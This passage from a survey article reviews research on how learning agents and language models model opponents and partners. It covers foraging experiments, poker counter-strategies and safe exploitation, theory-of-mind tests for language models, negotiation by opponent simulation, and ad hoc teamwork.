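| Greedy forager (the training opponent) | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Forager that picks food at random | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Forager that picks food at random | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

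In thick fog, the modelling agent collected 3.33 pieces against the greedy forager, but only 2.23 when its heatmap was blank. It had evidently come to rely on the heatmap during play, though it relied on it less when it could see more.

With one-reward updates, the model instead mostly helped the value network to train. On the sparse map, one of the baseline's three runs in thick fog collapsed, and all three in thin fog ended with less than half of an equal share of the food. No modelling agent collapsed in any configuration. Once trained, the network could do without much of the model's information. When the modelling agent and the baseline each played the greedy forager on the sparse map in thin fog, blanking the heatmap reduced the modelling agent's advantage over the baseline from 1.50 pieces to 0.84. On the dense map in thick fog, the advantage fell only from 0.57 to 0.53.

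The model helped little against the tracker, at least when both learners had trained well. The tracker sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learner to take it first. Its destination therefore depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows, whereas an ordinary forager's destination depends on food and walls that the fog may hide. Dense food also made prediction less useful, because a forager that lost one piece could quickly find another. Wherever the baseline trained successfully on the dense map, the model added at most 0.23 pieces.

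The main weakness of the comparison is that the heatmap summarises a history of observations that the baseline did not receive. Some of the benefit may therefore come from memory rather than from inferring the rival's destination. This is more plausible given another experiment, in which Petran and Edelkamp gave each learner a map of where it had last seen food and the rival. Averaged over both kinds of update, the model's advantage fell from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces in thin fog, partly because the modelling agent did worse with the map. In thick fog, the advantage fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. A fairer test would use a baseline that received the same 50 observations but learned only from rewards.

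Blanking the heatmap is also an inconclusive test. The network had never trained with a blank heatmap, so the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its behavior as well as removing information. The random forager was new only to the value network, since the model's earlier training had included it. Some differences are also uncertain because each configuration had three runs. For example, the advantage of 0.31 against the random forager in thick fog has a standard deviation of 0.31.

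### Which predictions help

Petran and Edelkamp chose a prediction target that suits foraging. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues asked whether the best target changes from game to game. Their system, MIX, has a separate encoder network with memory for each of the four targets listed in the first section. The policy uses a learned mixture of the encoders' embeddings.

They also trained policies that used only one of the four embeddings, and compared these with MIX in four games.

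| Game | The agent's task | Targets that worked well alone | MIX compared with the best single target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Bet against one opponent with a three-card deck | Others' observations, future states | Slightly worse |
| Predator-prey | Touch exactly one of three predators at a time | Own future rewards | About the same |
| Level-based foraging | Collect food, some of which takes two agents | Own future rewards | Better |
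| Google Research Football | Score against a keeper and five defenders | Others' actions | Better |

The pattern makes sense for poker, where the opponent's observation includes the card most useful to the agent. Predicting actions, the most common choice in earlier work, generally did poorly outside football. Every target did badly in at least one game, so a researcher who tested only one target in one game could easily conclude that modelling doesn't work, or overestimate its benefit.

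Comparisons with earlier methods gave similarly mixed results. LIAM, which predicts others' current observations and actions, did about as well as MIX in Kuhn poker but did poorly in predator-prey. OMG, which predicts future states, was competitive in foraging but did worse than using no model in a version of predator-prey where the prey could see only part of the scene. The differences between methods generally grew when the opponents varied more in their behavior, since one good policy is enough when all opponents play alike.

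The no-model agent in these comparisons had no memory, as in the fog experiments, but Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also compared MIX with two other controls. One was a policy without memory that learned the same four predictions as side tasks. The other had a single encoder with memory, as large as MIX's four together, that learned all four predictions at once. MIX did better than both in foraging and football. When the prey could see every predator, MIX still beat the no-model agent, while the two controls did not. Extra training signals and a larger network therefore don't explain the whole advantage. The researchers didn't test a policy with memory that learned from rewards alone, though LIAM beat such an agent in its own experiments.

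### Models that nobody asked for

A policy with memory can learn to recognise other agents without being trained to predict them. An explicit model adds a richer training signal, although during play it usually works from the same observations as the policy and so in principle adds no information. A forager might receive a reward every 20 steps, but a model that predicts a rival's actions can learn from the rival's actual action at every step. In LIAM and MIX, the training targets also include information that the agent can't see during play.

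Researchers look for implicit models by probing, or training a simple classifier to read some fact from a network's internal activity. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) tested agents that had to spread out over several locations. A linear classifier could predict every agent's final destination from any one agent's hidden layers. But the agents had developed preferences for particular destinations during training, and they coordinated less well with unfamiliar partners that always went to a fixed place. An implicit model can evidently depend on the training partners as much as an explicit one can.

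A successful probe shows that a network has information about its opponent, but not that its policy uses that information. Ostrow, Yang and Seo tested for both in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*. They trained a recurrent network to play matching pennies against 310 rule-based opponents, and swapped the opponent every 150 rounds. The network's only inputs were its own last choice and whether it had won. It learned from rewards alone, but adapted to a new opponent in about 20 rounds. By then, a classifier could identify the type of opponent from the network's activity with 95% accuracy.

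Ostrow and colleagues then altered the network's activity in the middle of a game, so that the classifier would identify a different opponent. The network's win rate fell to chance. They changed the activity only in directions that had no direct effect on the network's choice, so the network was probably using the information about its opponent to decide how to play. An equally large change in random directions would be a helpful control, because any large change might disrupt the network.

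The same network played well against 193 opponents outside its training set. In 129 cases, its internal activity closely resembled its activity against a familiar opponent, which suggests it was reusing a strategy it already had. This looks like the type-based reasoning described earlier, learned without a list of types. The A2C agents that learned to identify their partners in the prisoner's dilemma had no explicit model either.

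Probes need a control too, because even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of what it has observed. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used an untrained network as the control when they tested whether an embedding trained to predict the agent's own rewards also contained information about its opponents. A classifier identified the opponent more accurately from the embedding than from the untrained network's activity in all three games they tested.

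Memory and a varied set of opponents seem to be enough in a game as simple as matching pennies, where each round takes one choice and the network can play millions of rounds. An explicit model is more useful when rewards are rare or the other agent is often out of sight.

### Playing well without adapting

An agent can also do without any model of the particular opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, where the value is the average result when both players play perfectly.

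Pluribus, one of the best-known poker programs, beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019 without adapting to its opponents' tendencies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it first computed a "blueprint" strategy by playing against five copies of itself. During play, it followed the blueprint in the first betting round, then searched a few moves ahead for something better. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for not adapting to the tendencies Pluribus could observe. An agent that moves away from equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable itself, and outside small games, existing methods needed far more hands than a person does to learn an opponent's weaknesses.

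With more than two players, equilibrium play no longer has the same guarantee. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* illustrates this with players on a ring who each want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each compute a different one will probably not end up evenly spaced. The developers therefore aimed to beat strong players in practice rather than guarantee an equilibrium, and this worked in poker.

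An agent that doesn't adapt to a weak opponent misses out on money that a better-informed player would have won. How much of that money it can safely win by adapting depends on what happens when its model of the opponent is wrong.

### The price of a wrong model

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 1, and its model predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the model is right, always playing paper wins 0.25 per round on average. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 per round. A strategy's exploitability is this worst-case loss, measured relative to the value of the game.

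| Strategy | Average result if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each action one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper one third of the time, otherwise a random action | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The third strategy keeps two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. It wins twice as much as the second strategy, which mixes the best response with equilibrium play and has the same worst case. Rock is useful because it beats scissors, the action that beats paper.

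Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the restricted Nash response, a way to find such strategies. The method modifies the game so that the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent then computes an equilibrium of the modified game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. This is ordinary equilibrium play when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent should play the equilibrium if p is below 2/3, the mixture of paper and rock if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is higher. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

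The experiments used two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each model was typically built by counting a poker program's actions over five million observed hands. The table shows results for strategies aimed at A60, a weak program, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player that folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
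| Restricted Nash response to the same model | +582 | +7 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | +51 |

The best response won a very large amount from A60 but lost heavily to the other seven opponents. The restricted response won only about a quarter as much from A60 but avoided most of those losses. The near-equilibrium strategy still did better against opponents other than A60 (counting a match against itself as 0), so the restricted response is worth using only if the agent has reason to think it is facing A60 or a similar opponent.

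An agent can keep several responses and choose between them during a match. Johanson and colleagues tested this with responses to four models, in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs they hadn't modelled, the agent with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy, while the agent with best responses did poorly.

### Safe exploitation

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a method by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm that does this by tracking the profit from the opponent's mistakes and never risking more than that amount. If a poker opponent has already given away 10 chips through bad folds, the agent can try a strategy that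 might lose up to 10.

In rock-paper-scissors, this method could never start exploiting an opponent, because an agent that plays each action a third of the time breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, and so accumulates no profit to risk. The method also needs an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute in large games. Jeary and Turrini relax this requirement by measuring safety relative to the worst case of the approximate strategy the agent already has.

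Another approach is to set a risk budget in advance. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) does this in Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation. When it is statistically confident that a frequency differs from equilibrium, it adds to its model the smallest difference consistent with the data. It then computes a restricted response, calculates exactly how much the worst possible opponent could win against that response, and plays it only if the amount is within the budget.

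This check doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can make the agent miss opportunities but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent earned 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play by the end of 800 hands, averaged over 24 flawed opponents. An agent with the same model that played a best response half the time and the equilibrium otherwise earned slightly more, 0.227, but at one point used a strategy that a perfect opponent could have beaten by 2.04 chips per hand. The average winnings don't reflect this risk because the flawed opponents never exploited it.

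Li and Huang also tested opponents that do take advantage. One played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response to the agent's new strategy. Against this opponent, the agent lost 1.25 chips per hand without a budget and 0.009 with one.

Playing safely reduces the agent's winnings. An agent that knew every opponent's exact strategy would have earned 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times as much. Much of the difference is due to slow learning. If an opponent's mistakes are small and spread over many decisions, confirming one may take about 1,000 observations of the same kind of situation, but 800 hands provide only a few dozen. Among 12 opponents of this sort, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. These results support Brown and Sandholm's complaint about sample sizes, even though the game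 is very small.

Learning from many opponents beforehand can reduce the number of hands an agent needs against a new one. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained *StratFormer*, a transformer, to predict its opponent's actions and choose its own, using 50 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em. Against 12 new opponents, it won on average 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did with the same cards. But the gains against the 12 add up to 1.27 big blinds per hand, and 0.821 big blinds came from a single opponent that raised far too often. Without that opponent, the average falls to about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12, all among the less exploitable half.

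Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as staying close to equilibrium safety because, against an equilibrium opponent, it lost only 0.05 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. This test is weak because an easily exploited strategy can also pass it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, which picks each action with equal probability, but loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

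### Computing time

A model also takes time to train and run, which papers often leave out when they report that an agent learned from fewer games. Höpner measured both game steps and computing time in a stag hunt on a grid, where one agent used a graph neural network to predict its partner's next action. That agent needed about three million fewer game steps to reach a given reward than an agent without a model. But each round of learning took 0.63 seconds instead of 0.32, and the agent without a model reached the same reward up to ten hours sooner. Höpner ran each method only twice, so the exact difference is uncertain.

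The extra time mattered because simulating the stag hunt took only about two milliseconds per step. If each step required a slow simulator or a real robot, saving three million steps could easily be worth the extra computation. Simple models also need much less computation. Höpner found that a table of action counts barely lengthened each round of learning, although its effect on rewards in the stag hunt varied too much between runs to interpret.

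The computing time neural models need varies a great deal with their design. In Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' predator-prey experiments, training took 3.2 hours without a model, 3.4 with LIAM, 4.3 with MIX, 8.5 with OMG and 25.6 with MeLIBA. The agent without a model took 2 milliseconds to choose an action. MIX took about 5, which would be fast enough for most games and many robots.

Safe exploitation is harder to scale. On one processor thread, Li and Huang's agent took 6.6 seconds to compute each restricted response in Leduc hold'em and 35 seconds in a slightly larger version. Checking the worst case took only a few milliseconds, but it requires going through the whole game tree. The agent could not do this in limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states.

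## Do language-model agents model the agents they meet?

Most of the learners in earlier sections started with no knowledge of other agents and acquired it by playing, sometimes over millions of games. An agent built on a large language model starts with a great deal of this knowledge, because its training text describes bluffing, haggling, tit-for-tat and common human mistakes. It can also adapt to a partner within a single conversation through in-context learning, because each new prompt contains a record of the partner's actions so far. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that deployed models have to adapt this way because retraining a large model for each user would cost too much.

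A language model might beat an opponent because it predicts the opponent's next action, tracks what the opponent believes, or has picked up a habit of play that happens to work. Tests often treat these as the same ability, which makes good results harder to interpret.

### Playing well, predicting and tracking beliefs

Riemer and colleagues tested several open models, now old, in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right 97% of the time. When asked to choose its own move, it scored 0.97 points per round below perfect play, about the same as choosing at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have scored only 0.05 points per round below perfect play. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict "literal" theory of mind and the ability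 to adapt "functional" theory of mind. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the difference between them the knowing-doing gap.

Language models can also play better without predicting well. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A language model played the employee against an algorithm that anticipated the employee's expectations. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before choosing, its average payoff rose from 0.37 to 0.56 per round, about the same as people earned. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff rose by more than 50%, even though its predictions were right less than half the time. When GPT-4.1 wasn't asked to predict, it worked in only 5% of rounds and almost never changed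 its choice. Some of the benefit probably came from making the models less repetitive.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looked in a model's written reasoning for beliefs about its opponent. The 14-billion-parameter model played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each with 30 rounds, against five fixed strategies. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence, asked which strategy it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Its belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of action. The belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, while the action settled only near the end.

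When the opponent moved at random, the model recognized this only about a quarter of the time, but still gave the best action a probability of 0.87. Defecting is the best response to random play, and the model also tended to defect when unsure. Tit-for-tat was harder because the best response is to cooperate. The model ended up misidentifying the strategy in almost half of those rounds, and in 95% of these it had identified it correctly earlier in the same reasoning.

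Some of these errors came from missing evidence rather than faulty reasoning. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and if both players defected in all ten, tit-for-tat and constant defection produce identical records. The model's own defection had therefore removed the evidence that could have corrected its mistake.

### Repeated hide-and-seek

To measure the three abilities separately, researchers need an opponent whose beliefs they know. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used algorithms as opponents in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The game is equivalent to matching pennies, with the seeker as the matcher and one point won or lost per round. Some of the algorithms follow simple rules, such as repeating a move that has just won. Others use the recursive reasoning described earlier, up to ToM2, which models a player that is itself modelling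 someone. For these recursive opponents, the program reports before every round the exact probability that the opponent will choose each place and the exact probability the opponent assigns to each choice the language model could make.

Each live-play condition had 20 matches of 50 rounds. Larger models did not reliably do better. Against ToM2, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. Xie and colleagues also prompted models to write down the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best reply before choosing. The prompt raised GPT-5.4's score against ToM2 by 9.0 points as hider, but the gain of 1.7 as seeker was within the margin of error. The same prompt lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by about 30 points per match against the opponent that repeats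 winning moves.

Fine-tuning on examples of the best reply improved play more clearly. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 13.5 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterward, it won 2.3 as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. A second version, which also learned to write out the opponent's strategy and next move, improved its play too but still estimated the opponent's action probabilities poorly. Its mean squared error on six recorded games was 0.131, while always answering 0.5 would have given 0.052. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning, won more than 33 points per match against the opponent that repeats winning moves but about 1 or less against ToM2.

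Xie and colleagues next fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to predict the opponent's action probabilities directly. They told the model the opponent's type and parameter settings, and tested it on 60 recorded ten-round matches, so its predictions could not affect later play. Training cut its mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.010, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points instead of about 28. Always answering 0.5 gave a mean squared error of 0.059.

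Withholding the opponent's type and settings raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052 on a new set of matches. The model had mostly learned to use a description of its opponent, and could not work out that description from the opponent's moves. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the error without a description to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with descriptions always included. However, predictions of the simplest learning opponent got worse.

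GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness. When given the exact rules the opponent used to update its beliefs, it calculated the opponent's action probability to within 0.001 at 52 of 54 points, so it could do the arithmetic. Without the rules, its error over 24 matches was 0.064 when it reported only a prediction and 0.059 when it also reported what the opponent believed, a difference that could easily be chance. Those reports of the opponent's beliefs had about twice the error of always answering 0.5.

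Xie and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the opponent's actual belief. This raised the share of decisions in which the model chose the best action from 66.7% to 96.3%. The model also chose better with the opponent's actual beliefs than with beliefs taken from other matches, so it was responding to their content.

These percentages come from 54 decisions in six matches (52 correct against 36) and measure choices on recorded games instead of wins in live ones. Using a correct belief is also easy in this game, since a hider that knows the seeker expects it on the left can go right. The live matches used GPT-5.4 with its extended reasoning switched off, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can have some of the three abilities without the others than of how well current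 models perform.

Sohail and colleagues found more impressive adaptation in GPT-5, an earlier model that reasons before answering. It played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three algorithms with increasing depths of reasoning. GPT-5 outscored human participants against all three, and was the only player whose score rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. It chose moves consistent with reasoning one level above each opponent, whereas people reliably did this only against the simplest. The people had three seconds per move, which makes the comparison less fair.

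The two results are compatible. To win these games, an agent needs to know which move is most likely, and it can do so even if it gets the exact probability wrong. Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's depth of reasoning by fitting mathematical models to its choices. Xie and colleagues object that such a fit doesn't necessarily show how the language model made those choices.

### Simulating the other side of a negotiation

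If language models don't reliably form good models of other agents on their own, a designer can add one. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* does this for repeated negotiation, using the form of fictitious play introduced in an earlier section, and leaves the weights unchanged. Without this help, when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with full access to their history, the results in the last five negotiations were mostly no better than in the first five.

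Before each message, the agent goes through these steps:

1. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the other side tends to behave, and takes on its role.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and drafts a message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation from each draft, with the second model answering for the other side.
4. It sends the draft that led to the highest simulated reward.

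When the second model cannot confidently predict the other side's reply, it is instructed to assume one that favours the agent. This encourages the agent to try untested offers.

In one of the paper's two games, a seller with costs of 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay at most 63, so a deal normally divides a surplus of 20. The table shows how much each method added to the buyer's average reward, compared with the same language model answering directly. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

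| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model scores the drafts without simulating | +0.7 | +4.1 | −1.8 |
| The agent imagines the simulation in its own reasoning | 0.0 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Full simulation, but drafts not based on different strategies | −1.2 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Full method | +3.0 | +10.0 | +4.8 |

The full method did best with all three models, but simulating the opponent wasn't enough alone. Without varied drafts, two of the three buyers did worse than with no method. Accurately forecasting the reply helps little when the drafts are nearly the same. Simulation also helped less in other roles. With Qwen3 as the seller, scoring the drafts without simulation added 18.1, and the full method added 18.5.

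The paper also tests the opponent model directly by comparing the draft ranked highest using the model's replies with the draft ranked highest using the real opponent's replies. The two matched more often as the history grew, which is better evidence of learning about the opponent than rewards alone. But every opponent was another language model, mostly versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and language models may be easier for a language model to imitate than people are.

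### Explicit structures for an opponent's decisions

In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) build a graph of how the opponent makes decisions, rather than simulating a negotiator whose replies don't show what led to them. Their method, Structured Opponent Modeling, is unrelated to Self Other-Modeling, which has the same abbreviation. The graph's form comes from structural causal models, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable is a function of the variables that point to it.

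The graph starts with arrows directly from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each action, a language model suggests intermediate steps that might explain it, such as what the opponent believed the others would do. The method adds these steps to the graph, merges those with the same meaning, and drops the least frequent. To predict the next action, the language model works through the graph one variable at a time, each time using examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

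In one test, players choose numbers from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. With GPT-4o as the language model, agents using the method won 53% of games on average across seven kinds of opponent. Agents using K-level reasoning, which prompts the model to reason recursively about the other players, won 45%, and those using ordinary step-by-step reasoning won 35%. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, agents using the method survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for K-level reasoning.

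Cao and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. Their "prediction error" is a percentage measure of how far predictions deviated from the opponent's actions.

| Version | Prediction error | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
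| With examples of successful reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

The direct arrows account for most of the improvement in prediction, but the intermediate steps account for most of the improvement in winning. The steps may have helped the agent choose its own number as well as forecast the others', or a small gain in accuracy may matter a lot when only the closest guess wins. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the arrows are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes of the opponent's behaviour. They did not intervene on a belief in the graph to test whether the opponent's action would change.

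One agent can use an explicit opponent model that another agent built. When the much smaller Llama 3 8B used a graph and examples that GPT-4o had collected while playing an opponent, its win rate against that opponent rose from 7% to 31%. The baseline Llama agent didn't have GPT-4o's experience, so the gain could come from the stored examples as much as from the graph.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, leave even less to the language model. In MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, they describe every strategy by six features, such as how many workers gather resources and whether the player attacks or defends. A small network learns from practice battles how likely any strategy is to beat any other. During play, the language model identifies the opponent's strategy, the system searches all possible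 strategies for the one most likely to beat it, and the language model turns that strategy into a plan. This is a type-based method with a very long list of types. It avoids the failure that Riemer and colleagues found, because the language model no longer has to choose a response based on its prediction, but it would still have trouble with a strategy that the six features can't describe.

### Criticism of story-based tests

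In the usual tests of theory of mind, a language model reads a short story, often a version of the Sally-Anne test that ToMnet passed in a grid world, and answers questions about what the characters believe. It doesn't interact with a partner. *DialToM* (2026) describes tests like these as passive and retrospective because they ask about a state of mind that is already fixed. Riemer and colleagues go further, calling most of them "broken". People who can predict what someone will do normally use that prediction when they act, so asking them for the prediction is a fair test, but a language model also has to be tested on whether it acts on its predictions.

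*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answers false-belief questions. One group of components detects that a representation no longer matches the world, and another retrieves the answer. The same mechanism operates when the question is about an outdated photograph rather than a person's belief. Answering correctly therefore isn't evidence of a special faculty for understanding minds, though an agent could still use such a mechanism to predict others.

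Wrong answers can also be misleading. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that models failed after small changes to the stories, such as making an opaque bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports later work in which stating the implications of such a change removed many of the errors. Those errors apparently came from missing a physical fact, such as that people can see into a transparent bag, rather than from a failure to reason about beliefs.

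In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined 113 works from 1999 to 2026 to see how often researchers test the prediction an agent needs when choosing an action, which is how a person will respond to it. Such a test must meet three conditions: the system or the experimenter chooses an action, a real person responds, and the researchers score a forecast of that response. In nine of the works, the main evaluation measured a person's response to a chosen action, and only two of these also scored a suitable forecast. One forecast was of what learners would do next in an educational game, and the other was of how much people would trust a robot after seeing it succeed or fail. None of the 25 works on language models contained an experiment that met all three conditions.

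Recorded conversations can't easily fill this gap. Negotiators may make concessions when they already expect to agree. A model trained on transcripts would then learn that concessions come before agreement, but not whether conceding would help with a stubborn counterpart. Jiang and Wang therefore propose choosing by coin toss between conceding an item and repeating the offer with a justification. The model would first predict the person's reply to each message. To pass, it would have to beat one predictor that uses only the conversation so far and another that uses only each message's average success rate.

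The audit has limits. One author, who knew the hypothesis, classified all the works, though a second author checked the decisive classifications without seeing the first author's answers. They also broadened the rule for including works after collecting the sample, and found both successful cases only in a later, targeted search. Other successful cases may therefore exist, but it is still striking that none of the 25 language-model works was one. Passing a forecast test also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the educational game, a model that predicted learners better led to a teaching policy that earned less reward.

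### The case for keeping story-based tests

In stories, unlike live games, researchers control exactly what each character knows, so they can find out which step of the reasoning fails. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used a test that asks first about a character's state of mind and then about what the character will do. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the state-of-mind questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behavior questions, even though each question had just two possible answers. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised its score on the behavior questions to 63.2%. A single overall score of 51.5% does not show this gap, so Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two abilities separately.

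GPT-5.4 had roughly the opposite problem in hide-and-seek, where it could use a belief but had trouble inferring one. The stories give most of the evidence outright, while a model has to interpret a game history, so the two kinds of test can expose different weaknesses.

Some of the results on the newest models come from story tests that were made harder. A question may ask where Ann thinks Bob thinks Carl thinks the cake is, but if all three watched someone move the cake and saw one another watching, the answer is just where the cake is now. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked an existing set of 120 questions with four layers of belief and found that only three depended on four separate events. It introduced new stories in which every layer depends on a different event. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models answered directly.

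| Model | One layer | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The slight rise at five layers for two of the models may come from the test's design, because the deepest belief usually concerns one of the earliest events in the story, and a model that names an early location can be right by luck. People also did poorly, answering about 9% of the questions with four or five layers correctly, though they couldn't reread the stories.

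When models were wrong, they often gave the answer to a question with fewer layers. You and colleagues reduced such errors by limiting the language model to listing who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then worked out the nested beliefs from the list. On the written stories, this raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at four layers from 42% with step-by-step reasoning to 76%. The model could evidently extract much of the information it needed, but often made mistakes when combining it.

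## Why does modelling others matter for multi-agent systems?

Agents that have prepared together can often coordinate with very little modelling of each other. For example, a football team practises its moves, and engineers give a fleet of robots a shared communication protocol. Models of others become more useful when agents meet without such preparation. If their interests also conflict, each agent has to judge what the other wants and whether it will keep its promises.

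### Teamwork without preparation

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced the problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which agents share a goal but have had no chance to coordinate beforehand. One example in the paper is a group of strangers in a foreign park who see someone fall off a bicycle. Everyone wants to help, but nobody knows who has a phone or who can run fast. Someone trained in first aid should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor. A good teammate therefore has to estimate what the others can do, what they know, and how they will react to its actions.

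Sometimes an agent also has to know how a teammate learns. In work that the paper summarises, Stone and Sarit Kraus studied two agents that take turns pulling levers to maximise their combined winnings. One agent, the teacher, knows the average payoff of every lever but can't talk to the other agent, the learner, or reprogram it. The learner can't reach the best lever and always pulls whichever of its own levers has paid best on average so far.

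Suppose the best lever always pays 10. One of the learner's two levers always pays 5, and the other pays 16 or 0 with equal probability. The learner has seen the first pay 5 and the second pay 0, once each, so it will keep pulling the lever that pays 5. The teacher can demonstrate the risky lever by pulling it, but this earns the pair 2 less on average than pulling the best lever. Half the time the risky lever pays 16, which raises its observed average to 8, and the learner switches to it, gaining 3 per turn on average. If the learner has only one turn left, the demonstration adds an average of 1.5 to its reward, which is less than the 2 the pair gives up, so the teacher shouldn't demonstrate. With two turns left it adds 3, so the teacher should. A teacher that assumed the learner already knew the payoffs would never give the demonstration.

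To compare two agents as ad hoc teammates, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a competent team from a large pool, removing one member at random and letting each agent take the empty place in turn. The agent with the higher total score over many teams and tasks is the better teammate. The test measures only results, so an agent can score well either by recognising its teammates or by having one policy that works with nearly everyone. Much of the later research is about which of these an agent is doing.

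### The Overcooked study

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known experiment on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, using a simple version of the video game Overcooked that they built. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points.

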